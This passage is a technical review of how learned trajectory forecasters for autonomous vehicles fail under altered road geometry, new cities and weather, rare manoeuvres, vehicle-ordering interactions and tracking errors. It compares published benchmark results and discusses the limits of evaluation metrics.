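Bahari and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.7 and used the tightest radius in the altered scene. If the vehicle's recorded past speed was above $v_{\max}$, they reduced it. In the smooth turn above, the tightest radius is about 12.7 metres, so the limit is about 9.3 metres per second, or 34 km/h.

They then searched for failures by running the forecaster on 60 bends for each scene and keeping the bend that put the largest share of forecast points off the road. They counted off-road points because an altered road has no recorded future from which to calculate a displacement error. The table gives the percentage of scenes with at least one off-road point.

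| Forecaster | As recorded | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three were among the leading open-source learned models of the time. For LaneGCN, the test used only the most probable predicted path. In the scenes where that path failed, about a third of its points were off the road on average.

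The lane follower steers along the centre of the lane within the limits of a car's dynamics. Its results of zero show that a car could drive the altered roads at the given speeds, not that the lane follower forecasts well.

### Whether the bends were a fair test

Bahari and colleagues chose the scenes because the models failed on them. The 66 per cent is the share of scenes in which LaneGCN failed on at least one of 60 bends. It doesn't measure how often LaneGCN would fail on an ordinary drive through another city.

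The failure rate also depends heavily on how sharp the bends are. LaneGCN failed in 8 per cent of scenes at strength 1 and 35 per cent at strength 3, on a scale where the illustrations above have strength 6 and the full test has strength 9.

But other networks often failed in the same scenes. Of the scenes where WIMP failed, LaneGCN also failed in 63 per cent and DATF in 82 per cent. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same kinds of bend without searching for the worst one in each scene, and measured the total probability that a forecaster gave to paths leaving the road. For LaneGCN, this probability rose from 0.7 per cent on the recorded roads to between 38 and 64 per cent, depending on the type of bend.

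Bahari and colleagues also looked for real streets that resembled their altered ones. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 metres wide, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They used LaneGCN's map encoder to find the ten closest matches to an altered scene, then ran the forecaster on them. The predicted paths left the road in some of these places and stayed on it in others. This counters the objection that such roads don't exist, but the paper shows only examples and gives no failure rate. The street maps also contain no recorded traffic, so the approaching vehicles must still have been artificial.

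### Why the forecasts left the road

Bahari and colleagues suspected that the models relied on past motion, which was enough for most of the training scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues likewise noticed that the forecasts hardly changed when the road did. But when they trained a version of LaneGCN without past motion, its off-road probability on double turns rose from 64 to 69 per cent. Reliance on past motion therefore can't be the whole explanation. A network trained mostly on straight driving may also learn to forecast straight paths by default.

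Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of original and altered scenes, but this reduced its failure rate only from 66 to 46 per cent. Its error on the original scenes did not rise. They tested it on the same three kinds of bend used in retraining, so the gain could be smaller on other road shapes.

Hallgarten and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the coordinates. Their method finds each lane that the vehicle could follow and describes every position by its distance along the lane and to the side of it. In these coordinates a bend becomes a straight line, so even a model that only extends past motion will follow the road. LaneGCN's off-road probability on altered roads fell to about 3 per cent.

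This robustness came with lower accuracy on the original scenes, where LaneGCN's minADE with six modes rose from 0.65 to 0.74 metres. Staying on the road also did not make the forecasts accurate. On the altered roads, the most probable path ended more than 2 metres from the reference in 70 to 86 per cent of scenes, although the reference was an artificially bent version of the recorded future.

### Real roads with unfamiliar layouts

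The forecasters in those experiments date from 2020 to 2022. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) provide more recent measurements from real roads in *ControlledShifts*. They converted the map of each of about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset into a graph, grouped the graphs by shape and held out the most distinctive groups for testing. The training scenes included dense junctions and wide avenues, while the held-out scenes were mostly long, fairly straight corridors.

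The table gives the minFDE with six modes, in metres.

| Forecaster | Parameters | Familiar layouts | Held-out layouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network without map or neighbours | 0.6 million | 8.04 | 7.68 | −5% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.53 | 3.46 | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 3.88 | 4.56 | +17% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.72 | 2.93 | +8% |
| MTR (reduced version) | 27.2 million | 3.24 | 3.49 | +8% |

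When Navarro and colleagues split the same scenes at random, no model's error changed by more than 1.3 per cent, so the increases come from the choice of roads.

In the first row, the simple network did slightly better on the held-out roads, which suggests that the motion there was easier to predict. But the four map-based forecasters did worse on them. A road can be unfamiliar to a model without being difficult to drive, so engineers who look for weaknesses only in complicated junctions could miss this kind of failure.

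The two largest models lost the least accuracy in relative terms, but the networks also differ in design, and Navarro and colleagues trained each one only once per split. A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts either, since AutoBot's error rose the most and it still finished marginally ahead of MTR.

### New cities and weather in the Shifts dataset

A new city has different road layouts and different driving habits. Drivers there may leave smaller gaps, for example, or treat a yellow light differently. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for measuring such changes, with 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. The dataset covers six places and labels each scene by season, time of day and precipitation.

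In the standard split, the training set and the familiar test set contain only dry scenes from Moscow. The shifted test set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, and includes rain, sleet and snow. Researchers can use a separate development set while they adjust their models, and its shifted scenes come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin.

Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of forecaster, each a group of five networks whose outputs were combined. The errors are in metres and are for the best of five modes.

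| Forecaster and measure | Dry Moscow | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, minADE | 0.78 | 1.01 | +31% |
| Behavioural cloning, minFDE | 1.64 | 2.28 | +39% |
| Deep imitative model, minADE | 0.73 | 0.92 | +26% |
| Deep imitative model, minFDE | 1.49 | 2.00 | +34% |

On the shifted development set, the minADE rose by only 16 and 9 per cent. The difficulty of moving to another city therefore varies. Groups of five networks had lower errors than single networks in most cases, but their relative increase in error in the new cities was about the same for behavioural cloning and slightly larger for the deep imitative model.

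The dataset labels city and weather separately, but the shifted test in the standard split changes both at once. Based on the published scene counts, at most about a fifth of the scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor had any precipitation. For weather alone to explain the increase in error, the error in those scenes would have to be more than twice as high as in dry Moscow. That is possible, but the change of city probably explains most of the increase. Running the Moscow model on wet and snowy Moscow scenes would test this directly. The dataset contains about 69,000 such scenes, which the standard split leaves unused.

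The dataset probably also understates the effect of bad weather on a working vehicle. Malinin and colleagues removed scenes in which an onboard system failed or the perception software reported something physically impossible, such as vehicles passing through each other. Heavy rain or snow can cause such errors. Their forecasting models also received no direct information about rain, because the weather labels were meant for analysis, whereas a human driver who sees a wet road expects other cars to brake earlier.

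There is little other evidence on weather. Navarro and colleagues note that motion datasets generally don't record it. Researchers therefore still use the Shifts dataset, including to test software that detects unfamiliar conditions, as in *Forecasting the Past* (2026).

### Training in one place and testing in another

Comparisons between datasets cover far more places, but they are harder to interpret because each dataset has its own map format, recording length and rules for choosing scenes. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted three large datasets to a common format, with two seconds of past motion and six seconds to forecast, and kept only vehicles. It then trained forecasters on each dataset and tested them on all three.

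These are their results for MTR. The score is the Brier-minFDE, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Training paths | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

A forecaster trained on Argoverse 2 did more than twice as badly on Waymo's recordings as one trained on Waymo's own data. The Waymo-trained model generalized better, and on nuScenes it did almost as well as the model trained on nuScenes.

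Some of this gap comes from differences between datasets rather than between streets. Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) found in *OmniTraj* that pedestrian forecasting models often fail on a new dataset because its frame rate is different. Giving their model the frame rate cut the error by over 70 per cent in difficult cases. Feng and colleagues had already matched the frame rates, but the companies may still clean their tracks differently.

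To reduce these differences, they compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each city and again scored its forecasts with Brier-minFDE.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The local model performed best in every city. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to driving on the left. That is reasonable for Singapore, but it doesn't explain why the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore. The results are also asymmetric, since the Pittsburgh model did fairly well in Boston but not vice versa.

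In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) asked whether engineers could predict such losses. They trained a network to compress scenes from 24 datasets into short lists of numbers, and described each dataset as a Gaussian distribution over these numbers. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each pair, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Its value generally depends on the direction of the comparison, so it can reflect cases where a model transfers better from one dataset to another than the reverse. Across 552 pairings of a training set with a different test set, a smaller divergence went with a smaller forecast error. A company could use this to choose training data for a new city, though it would need some recordings from that city first.

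A forecaster's performance on the dataset it was trained on is a poor guide to its performance on others. *STEP* (2025) compared forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. FJMP performed about as well as Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but much worse on rounD. When the models had no further training, a third model, ADAPT, usually performed best on rounD.

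### Larger models and pooled data

If unfamiliar places cause the errors, training on data from more places should reduce them. In Feng and colleagues' table, pooling the three datasets improved MTR's score on nuScenes from 2.86 to 2.27 but made no difference on Waymo, which supplied most of the pooled data. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) reports the same pattern for a newer forecaster, PerReg+.

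The gains on nuScenes were largest for uncommon manoeuvres such as right U-turns, where the score improved from 8.13 to 2.98. But in the hardest cases, where extending the past motion would miss by 50 metres or more, the score improved only from 4.25 to 4.20.

The pooled training data included recordings from every dataset in the test, so these results don't show that pooling closes the gap for a new city. Feng and colleagues' results for AutoBot allow a cleaner comparison. When it was trained on 30,000 samples from Waymo, its error was 4.42 on nuScenes and 4.04 on Argoverse 2. Training on all 1.8 million Waymo samples, sixty times as many, lowered the errors to 3.73 and 3.23, reductions of 16 and 20 per cent. Models trained on the local data still had lower errors, at 3.36 and 2.51.

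The effect of model size is less clear. MTR has 40 times as many parameters as AutoBot in this comparison. When both were trained on Waymo, MTR did better than AutoBot on nuScenes (3.10 against 3.73) but worse on Argoverse 2 (3.63 against 3.23).

In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the largest study of scale, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models, with up to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computing power for training, the models' error and number of failures in simulated driving fell steadily. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also found that larger motion models were more accurate, provided they had enough training data.

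Baniodeh and colleagues found signs of a floor, however. The loss $L$ fitted the computing power $C$ best with a constant added:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_{\infty},\qquad b<0.$$

The constant $L_{\infty}$ might reflect real unpredictability in traffic, or only the limits of the study's data and the models' inputs. The study is strong evidence that scale improves forecasting in general, but only indirect evidence about unfamiliar places, because none of its main questions concerned cities outside the training data.

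Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, offer the clearest evidence against relying on dataset size. All the forecasters they trained on Waymo's larger dataset transferred poorly to Argoverse 2, although they had expected better transfer in this direction than in the reverse. The minADE of QCNet, a network with 7.6 million parameters, doubled from 0.34 to 0.70 metres. Their own model, which has 345,000 parameters and represents paths as polynomials to rule out jagged motion, went from 0.36 to 0.61. When they trained this small model on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Waymo, the error of its most probable path did not rise.

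This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that Waymo's data transferred best. One likely reason is that the two teams cut the recordings differently. Yao and colleagues gave the models five seconds of past motion instead of Waymo's usual one. The turn or sudden braking that made a scene interesting may then have fallen into the past, leaving easier motion to predict. They also suggest that Waymo's cleaner tracks prepared the models badly for noisier ones. QCNet was at a further disadvantage because they had to limit the number of road users and map elements it processed to fit it into memory. The experiment shows that a larger dataset can be worse preparation if its scenes or tracks differ in the wrong way from those the model meets later, but it doesn't show that more data is itself harmful.

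With little training data, learned models can forecast less accurately than simple rules. *TrajEvo* used a language model to evolve short forecasting programs on the small ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings. The programs outperformed all the neural networks tested on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which neither the programs nor the networks had trained on.

Further training on local recordings is the most dependable remedy so far. In *STEP*'s roundabout test, forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and then on a small part of rounD performed about as well as, and sometimes better than, a model trained on rounD from scratch, and they needed far less computation. A company can collect such recordings in a new city with safety drivers before it carries passengers there. This remedy is not available to a vehicle that meets an unfamiliar road layout on an ordinary trip.

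## Rare behaviour, missed interactions and tracking errors

Forecasts also fail on roads that the training recordings cover well. A cyclist may do something that rarely appears in those recordings. Two drivers may settle who goes first in a way the model did not forecast, or the tracking software may supply a wrong position.

### Why models learn rare behaviour poorly

Training lowers the average loss over all scenes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the scenes contains rare behaviour, the average is

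$$\bar L=(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{common}}+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{rare}}.$$

Assume the loss is the error in metres and one scene in a hundred is rare. Cutting the error in the rare scenes by 1 metre lowers the average by 1 centimetre, which is only slightly more than the gain from cutting the error in ordinary scenes by 1 centimetre. A model can therefore score well without learning to forecast a U-turn.

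*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the rare errors are. It ranked each model's nuScenes forecasts separately by error and averaged the errors in the worst 1 per cent. The table gives the minFDE in metres for five modes and a six-second horizon.

| Forecaster | All cases | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.61 | 21.69 |
| Q-EANet | 2.45 | 18.78 |
| LAformer | 2.42 | 19.03 |
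| SAIL | 2.42 | 17.21 |

In the worst cases, even the best of five predicted paths ended about 20 metres from the recorded position. MTR had the lowest minADE of the four models over all cases but the largest end-point error in its worst cases, so a low average error does not mean that the largest errors are small.

Rao and colleagues also sorted the cases by manoeuvre. Q-EANet's end-point error was 0.89 metres for normal driving, 1.15 for abrupt braking, 1.37 for tight turns and 1.64 for abrupt lane changes. These errors are much lower than those in the table, probably because this test allowed more paths per forecast.

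The largest forecast errors don't necessarily occur in the most dangerous scenes. Rao and colleagues ranked the scenes by how soon the vehicles would collide, then compared the riskiest 5 per cent with the 5 per cent that were hardest to forecast. Only 1.4 per cent of the scenes in either group were in both, whereas two groups picked at random would share about 2.6 per cent. One likely reason is that a car following another too closely is at risk but easy to forecast. Halving the worst errors may therefore make little difference in the most dangerous encounters.

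Nor is a large error always the sign of a faulty forecast, since some drivers brake or swerve with no warning.

These categories also miss some unusual road users. A cyclist riding steadily on the wrong side of the road makes no abrupt manoeuvre, and the constant-velocity baseline would forecast that cyclist well, but a model that relies on lane directions might not. *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023) found that about 7 per cent of the paths from a forecaster called DenseTNT led into oncoming traffic. Adding a step that discards such paths reduced the share to zero. This step is sensible for the cars in that test, but it would delete the correct forecast for a wrong-way cyclist.

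### Training on more of the hard cases

The simplest remedy is resampling, or showing the model its hardest training cases more often. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (Park, Surana and colleagues, 2025) compares resampling with several alternatives, using QCNet and Waymo's recordings. All errors are in metres, with six modes.

| Training method | Hardest 1%, minADE | 99.9th percentile of minADE | All cases, minFDE |
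|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.81 | 8.42 | 0.654 |
| Resampling | 4.30 | 8.01 | 0.668 |
| Retraining only the decoder on balanced data | 4.45 | 8.42 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive loss, which groups hard cases together | 4.12 | 6.71 | 0.613 |
| Adding simulated scenes without special guidance | 4.56 | 7.91 | 0.612 |
| GALTraj, Park and colleagues' method | 3.43 | 6.05 | 0.558 |

The first column makes every remedy look better than it is. Park and colleagues chose the hardest 1 per cent by the standard model's errors, and some of those errors were due to chance, so a second model would not repeat them. The second column avoids this problem because it uses each model's own errors. Retraining the decoder seems to help in the first column but makes no difference in the second, whereas GALTraj improves both.

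Resampling made the average forecast slightly worse here, and it can make it much worse. In Rao and colleagues' comparison on the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, it reduced the end-point error in the hardest 1 per cent of cases from 2.54 to 2.17 metres but raised the overall error from 0.32 to 0.47. Park and colleagues attribute the worse average to overfitting, since the model trains repeatedly on the same few scenes.

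GALTraj first trains the forecaster in the usual way for two-thirds of the schedule, then finds the scenes where it still fails. A traffic simulator generates new versions of those scenes. It keeps the badly forecast road user close to the recorded path, lets the others move differently, and steers them away from collisions and off-road paths. Training then continues on the original and generated scenes together. This increases training time per pass through the data by up to 36 per cent but does not add computation in the vehicle.

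The method still needs a recorded example to start from. If no one in the recordings rides the wrong way, it has no wrong-way rider to vary.

SAIL combines altered training tracks with contrastive losses. It had the lowest errors in the hardest 1 per cent of pedestrian cases, with an end-point error of 1.69 metres, but its minADE on the easiest 95 per cent was 0.17 metres, against 0.14 for the standard model. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) instead combines several trained forecasters. The combination outputs only one path, so it gives a planner no alternatives to prepare for.

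### Pedestrians and cyclists

In 2019, Schöller and colleagues attributed part of constant velocity's success on the ETH and UCY recordings to how engineers had trained the competing networks. In one of the five recorded scenes, outside a hotel, most people walk up or down the image, whereas in the other four most walk across it. A simple network trained on those four scenes learned to predict sideways movement and had an ADE of 1.59 metres at the hotel. When they gave it each pedestrian's changes in position instead of positions in the image, the error fell to 0.45 metres, and with randomly rotated training examples it fell to 0.30, compared with 0.27 for constant velocity.

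These changes did not reduce accuracy, but they only brought the network level with the baseline. Schöller and colleagues also found that removing the older part of a pedestrian's history did not make the forecasts worse, and concluded that interactions between pedestrians were too complex for the networks to predict.

Newer networks do better on the same recordings. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists an average error of 0.22 metres for LMTraj-SUP, a forecaster based on a language model. Rao and colleagues report 0.17 for SAIL. For comparison, Schöller and colleagues got 0.28 from a constant-velocity model when they varied its direction at random and counted only the best of 20 attempts.

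But SAIL's figure is for the best of 25 paths. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods With Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2024) compared forecasters that output a single path and concluded that assuming constant velocity was a good approximation in most cases but could not reproduce some common pedestrian behaviour.

The baseline did even better on real sensor data. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad replayed just over four hours of lidar recordings from a test car in Tartu, Estonia. Standard detection and tracking software turned the recordings into tracks, and the forecasters received updated tracks every 0.4 seconds, as they would in traffic. The table gives the average error in metres over the next 4.8 seconds, counting only the most accurate of the paths allowed.

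| Forecaster | 1 path | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | Too slow |

When each model was limited to one predicted path, no learned model matched constant velocity. PECNet and SGNet don't give probabilities for their paths, so Zabolotnii and colleagues picked one at random, which makes the comparison unfair to those two models. GATraj gives probabilities, but its most probable path was still worse than the baseline's. None of the networks had been trained on recordings from Tartu, and many pedestrians there were standing still, which suits constant velocity. The result is a reason for caution when moving a forecaster from a benchmark into a car, but it is weaker evidence about the best current models because the networks date from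 2020 to 2023.

Cyclists have received less attention. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2025) explain in *Great GATsBi* that cyclists are hard to forecast because they can travel fast and can't move directly sideways, like cars, but often ignore lane boundaries and change direction suddenly, like pedestrians.

Riehl and colleagues filmed more than 25 cyclists on a circular track, with 6 to 22 riding at once. Of four simple physical formulas for forecasting their motion, constant velocity was the most accurate at every horizon from one to four seconds, though all four became less accurate further ahead. In one scene where a cyclist was about to overtake, the physical part of their model forecast a straight path, while the part that accounted for neighbouring cyclists forecast the swerve. The two parts combined performed better than earlier pedestrian forecasting models.

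The track had no cars, junctions or kerbs. That made it easier to isolate how cyclists react to one another, but the experiment can't show whether the model would predict a cyclist turning left across a car's path.

### Which vehicle goes first

When two vehicles approach the same point, the planner needs a forecast of which may go first. A forecaster can predict each path almost correctly and still get the order wrong. Its modes can also all be versions of the same outcome, a failure called *mode collapse*. Winner-take-all training tends to spread out one road user's modes, but it does not guarantee that the forecasts for two vehicles include both orders.

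In *Mode Collapse Happens*, a 2025 study from Delft University of Technology, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues searched nuScenes for pairs of vehicles that started on separate paths and reached a shared stretch of road within six seconds of each other. Only 351 of 16,756 possible pairs qualified, and 41 of these were in the test set.

To determine the order, they drew a line from one vehicle to the other and followed its direction $\theta$ over time:

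$$\Delta\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i).$$

At a crossing, the line between the two vehicles turns clockwise if one goes first and anticlockwise if the other does. The sign of $\Delta\theta$ therefore shows which goes first, even when the forecast positions are fairly inaccurate.

At each time step, Hugenholtz and colleagues also simulated one vehicle speeding up and the other slowing down, and then the reverse, within comfortable limits. If both versions avoided a collision, either vehicle could still go first. They stopped scoring forecasts once only one order remained possible, because a forecaster should get no credit for predicting an outcome that is already settled.

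One study compared AgentFormer, a 2021 network that produces five joint forecasts for the whole scene, with a constant-velocity forecast and an "oracle". The oracle knew every vehicle's path but not its speed, and tried to include every feasible order.

| Measure, in per cent | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps with the right order in the most probable forecast | 74.0 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
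| Time steps with the right order in at least one forecast | 89.3 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Time steps with a feasible order missing from every forecast | 69.8 | 100 | 18.6 |
| Pairs with the right order from the start | 56.1 | 78.0 | 73.2 |
| Pairs with the wrong order just before it was settled | 9.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

AgentFormer's most probable forecast correctly showed from the start which vehicle would go first for 23 of the 41 pairs, against 32 for constant velocity. In most encounters, the vehicle that was on course to arrive first did go first. Standard scoring would not have revealed this weakness, because AgentFormer's minADE for whole scenes was 2.86 metres, well below the 3.64 for constant velocity.

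The 69.8 per cent is easy to misread, because an order can be physically possible but very unlikely, for example when one driver has already begun to brake, and leaving it out may then be reasonable. Hugenholtz and colleagues consider most of the missing orders harmless for this reason. Two pairs are more worrying, because none of AgentFormer's five forecasts for them had the right order, even at the last moment when either order was still possible. The study covers few pairs, only six of them visible for a full six seconds beforehand, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in traffic.

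One remedy is to forecast every order, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three pairs that could each go either way allow up to eight. This is why even the oracle, limited to five forecasts, left out a feasible order in 18.6 per cent of the time steps. The Categorical Traffic Transformer, a network designed to forecast different orders, should have been a good test of this approach, but Hugenholtz and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. In their setup, all its forecasts were identical.

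Joint forecasts can also be less accurate for each road user. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of SceneTransformer, one that forecasts all road users together and one that forecasts each separately. For the ego vehicle's path, the joint version had a minADE of 0.49 metres and the separate version 0.31 metres. Each of the joint model's six forecasts has to cover the whole scene, which leaves fewer alternatives for any one vehicle.

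### Road users who should not matter

The main experiment by Roelofs and colleagues tested for the opposite failure, in which a forecast depends on road users who have no influence on the outcome. They had five people watch each scene, taken from Waymo's dataset, and mark everyone who affected how the ego vehicle drove. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of road users counted as relevant. Cyclists were more likely to be relevant than pedestrians or vehicles, and many of the vehicles were parked.

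Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the other road users and ran the forecasting models again. The recorded future stayed the same, so a model unaffected by irrelevant road users would have given the same forecast. The table gives the minADE in metres.

| Forecaster | Original scenes | Irrelevant road users deleted | Average change per scene, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
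| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 |

The average error hardly rose, because many forecasts improved (43 per cent for MultiPath++) while others got worse. When the direction of the change is ignored, as in the last column, the effect was 26 to 38 per cent of the original error. Most forecasts barely changed, but some errors changed by more than a metre and a few by up to 8 metres. In one scene, the forecasts no longer included the right turn that the vehicle took.

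Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. In a queue of five cars, people were told to mark only the one directly ahead, although braking at the front of the queue helps predict what will happen next. Deleting nearly nine in ten road users also creates unusually empty scenes. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change in error across all models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres.

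Other changes are harder to defend. Once the other vehicles were gone, some forecasts no longer followed the road layout, even though the map was still available. The networks had apparently learned to infer the road's position from the traffic. The same problem could occur for a vehicle on an empty street at night.

Training on scenes with some road users missing reduced the sensitivity, but the effect on ordinary accuracy depended on which ones Roelofs and colleagues removed. Their baseline version of MultiPath++ had a minADE of 0.900 metres. Removing background road users at random during training raised the error to 0.948. Removing only stationary ones lowered it to 0.819 and reduced the average change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183. More training data also improved accuracy and reduced the sensitivity.

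These experiments scored only forecasts of the ego vehicle's path, because the people who labelled the scenes saw them from that vehicle. Forecasts of other road users, which the planner relies on, could be either more sensitive or less.

### Errors in the tracks

If the tracking software gives a forecaster a wrong position, the forecast will start from that position.

Small errors can grow quickly. Constant velocity uses the last two positions, $y_0$ and $y_{-1}$, so its forecast for $n$ steps ahead is $(n+1)y_0-n\,y_{-1}$. If each measured position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the resulting error in the forecast is

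$$\sigma_n=\sigma\sqrt{(n+1)^2+n^2}.$$

If positions are measured ten times a second with an error of 5 centimetres each, a forecast that extends a straight line through the last two positions has a typical error of 2.2 metres at three seconds ahead from noise alone. Fitting the line to the last 11 positions reduces this to about 17 centimetres, but the forecast then responds more slowly to real changes. When a cyclist starts to turn, for example, the line is still partly based on positions from before the turn.

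The same calculation shows how far the worst small change to the history would shift the forecast, which matters if someone is trying to mislead the vehicle or if tracking errors line up. Moving the last two positions by 5 centimetres in opposite directions shifts the two-point forecast by about 3 metres. The worst pattern of 5-centimetre changes shifts the fitted-line forecast by about half a metre. A neural network has no such simple formula, so engineers have to search for the changes that shift its forecast most, much as Bahari and colleagues searched for the worst bends.

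Tracking software can also swap the identities of two people. If this happens as two pedestrians pass half a metre apart, each recorded path jumps sideways by half a metre in a tenth of a second, a speed of 5 metres per second. A forecaster could mistake this jump for a sudden dash into the road.

When the software loses a pedestrian behind a parked van, it may start a new track once the pedestrian reappears. The forecaster then has little history to use, as in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software kept discarding the pedestrian's history. While someone is hidden, the forecaster either has no track or relies on a guess, as it did for the front of the bus in the Cruise crash.

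Zabolotnii and colleagues measured the effect of short histories in their Tartu recordings by limiting the number of past positions, which were 0.4 seconds apart. The errors are in metres and are for the best of five forecast paths.

| Forecaster | 2 positions | 4 positions | 8 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATraj | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| SGNet | 2.19 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| PECNet | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
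| MUSE-VAE | 1.91 | 1.96 | 1.91 |

When given only two past positions, PECNet, SGNet and MUSE-VAE did worse with five attempts than constant velocity did with one. GATraj lost little accuracy, so a network can cope with short histories. The choice of forecaster matters here because the car may have to brake for a pedestrian who has just come into view nearby.

The Tartu experiment can't show how much of the error came from tracking, because the networks were also tested in a city they hadn't been trained on. In addition, the same imperfect tracking software recorded the later movements used to score their forecasts.

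Carrasco Limeros and colleagues isolated the effect of missing information by deleting parts of clean recordings. They tested two forecasters, DenseTNT on Argoverse and PGP on nuScenes. The table gives the minADE in metres, with 12 modes for DenseTNT and five for PGP.

| Missing input | DenseTNT | PGP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 1.30 |
| 20% of other road users | 0.765 | 1.32 |
| Half the observations of nearby road users | 0.773 | 1.34 |
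| All other road users | 0.803 | 1.42 |
| 20% of lane segments | 0.858 | 1.54 |

Removing a fifth of the lanes harmed forecasts more than removing every other road user, and it nearly doubled DenseTNT's miss rate, from 4.3 to 8.4 per cent. If forecasts hardly change when all other traffic is removed, either the models make little use of interactions or the recordings contain few that matter. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues favour the second explanation and call it a main weakness of current benchmarks. The averages may also hide large changes in individual scenes, as they did in the experiment by Roelofs and colleagues.

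The test was also mild because the model was always given a complete and accurate history of the road user whose path it had to forecast. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues mention swapped identities as a problem but do not simulate them.

Training on realistic tracks should make a forecaster less sensitive to tracking errors. Zabolotnii and colleagues decided against it because their tracks contained too many mistakes to serve as reference answers. A company with more resources could give the forecaster the noisy tracks as input and use cleaned-up versions of the same tracks as the recorded futures. It would need to test the forecaster on both noisy and cleaned-up tracks, since a network that learns to treat sudden movements as noise may also respond late when a pedestrian really does step into the road.

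## Why one recorded future cannot show whether a forecast was reasonable

A forecast with several modes describes a distribution of possible futures, but *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) notes that real scenes happen only once. In the first example, the forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of a left turn, and the cyclist turned left. That recording would also fit a true chance of 5 or 95 per cent, where the true chance is the share of cyclists who would turn left among all situations that look the same to the forecaster.

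### Two forecasters at a junction

At a certain junction, 70 per cent of cars go straight on and 30 per cent turn, and nothing visible beforehand shows which a car will do. Forecasters A and B both draw the two paths correctly, but A gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, while B gives them 99 and 1 per cent.

With two modes allowed, both forecasters have a displacement error of zero because one of the paths always matches. Their errors are also equal when only the most probable path counts, since both rank going straight first. But a planner that relied on B would assume a 1% chance of turning, although nearly a third of cars turn.

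*Log loss* does separate them. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened.

| Forecaster | Car goes straight | Car turns | Average over many cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70/30) | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| B (99/1) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

A is far better on average, but B has the lower loss on every car that goes straight. Anyone who compared the two on a single recording would prefer B seven times out of ten.

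At this junction, a few more recordings solve the problem. A comes out ahead if at least one of ten cars turns, and there is a 97 per cent chance of that.

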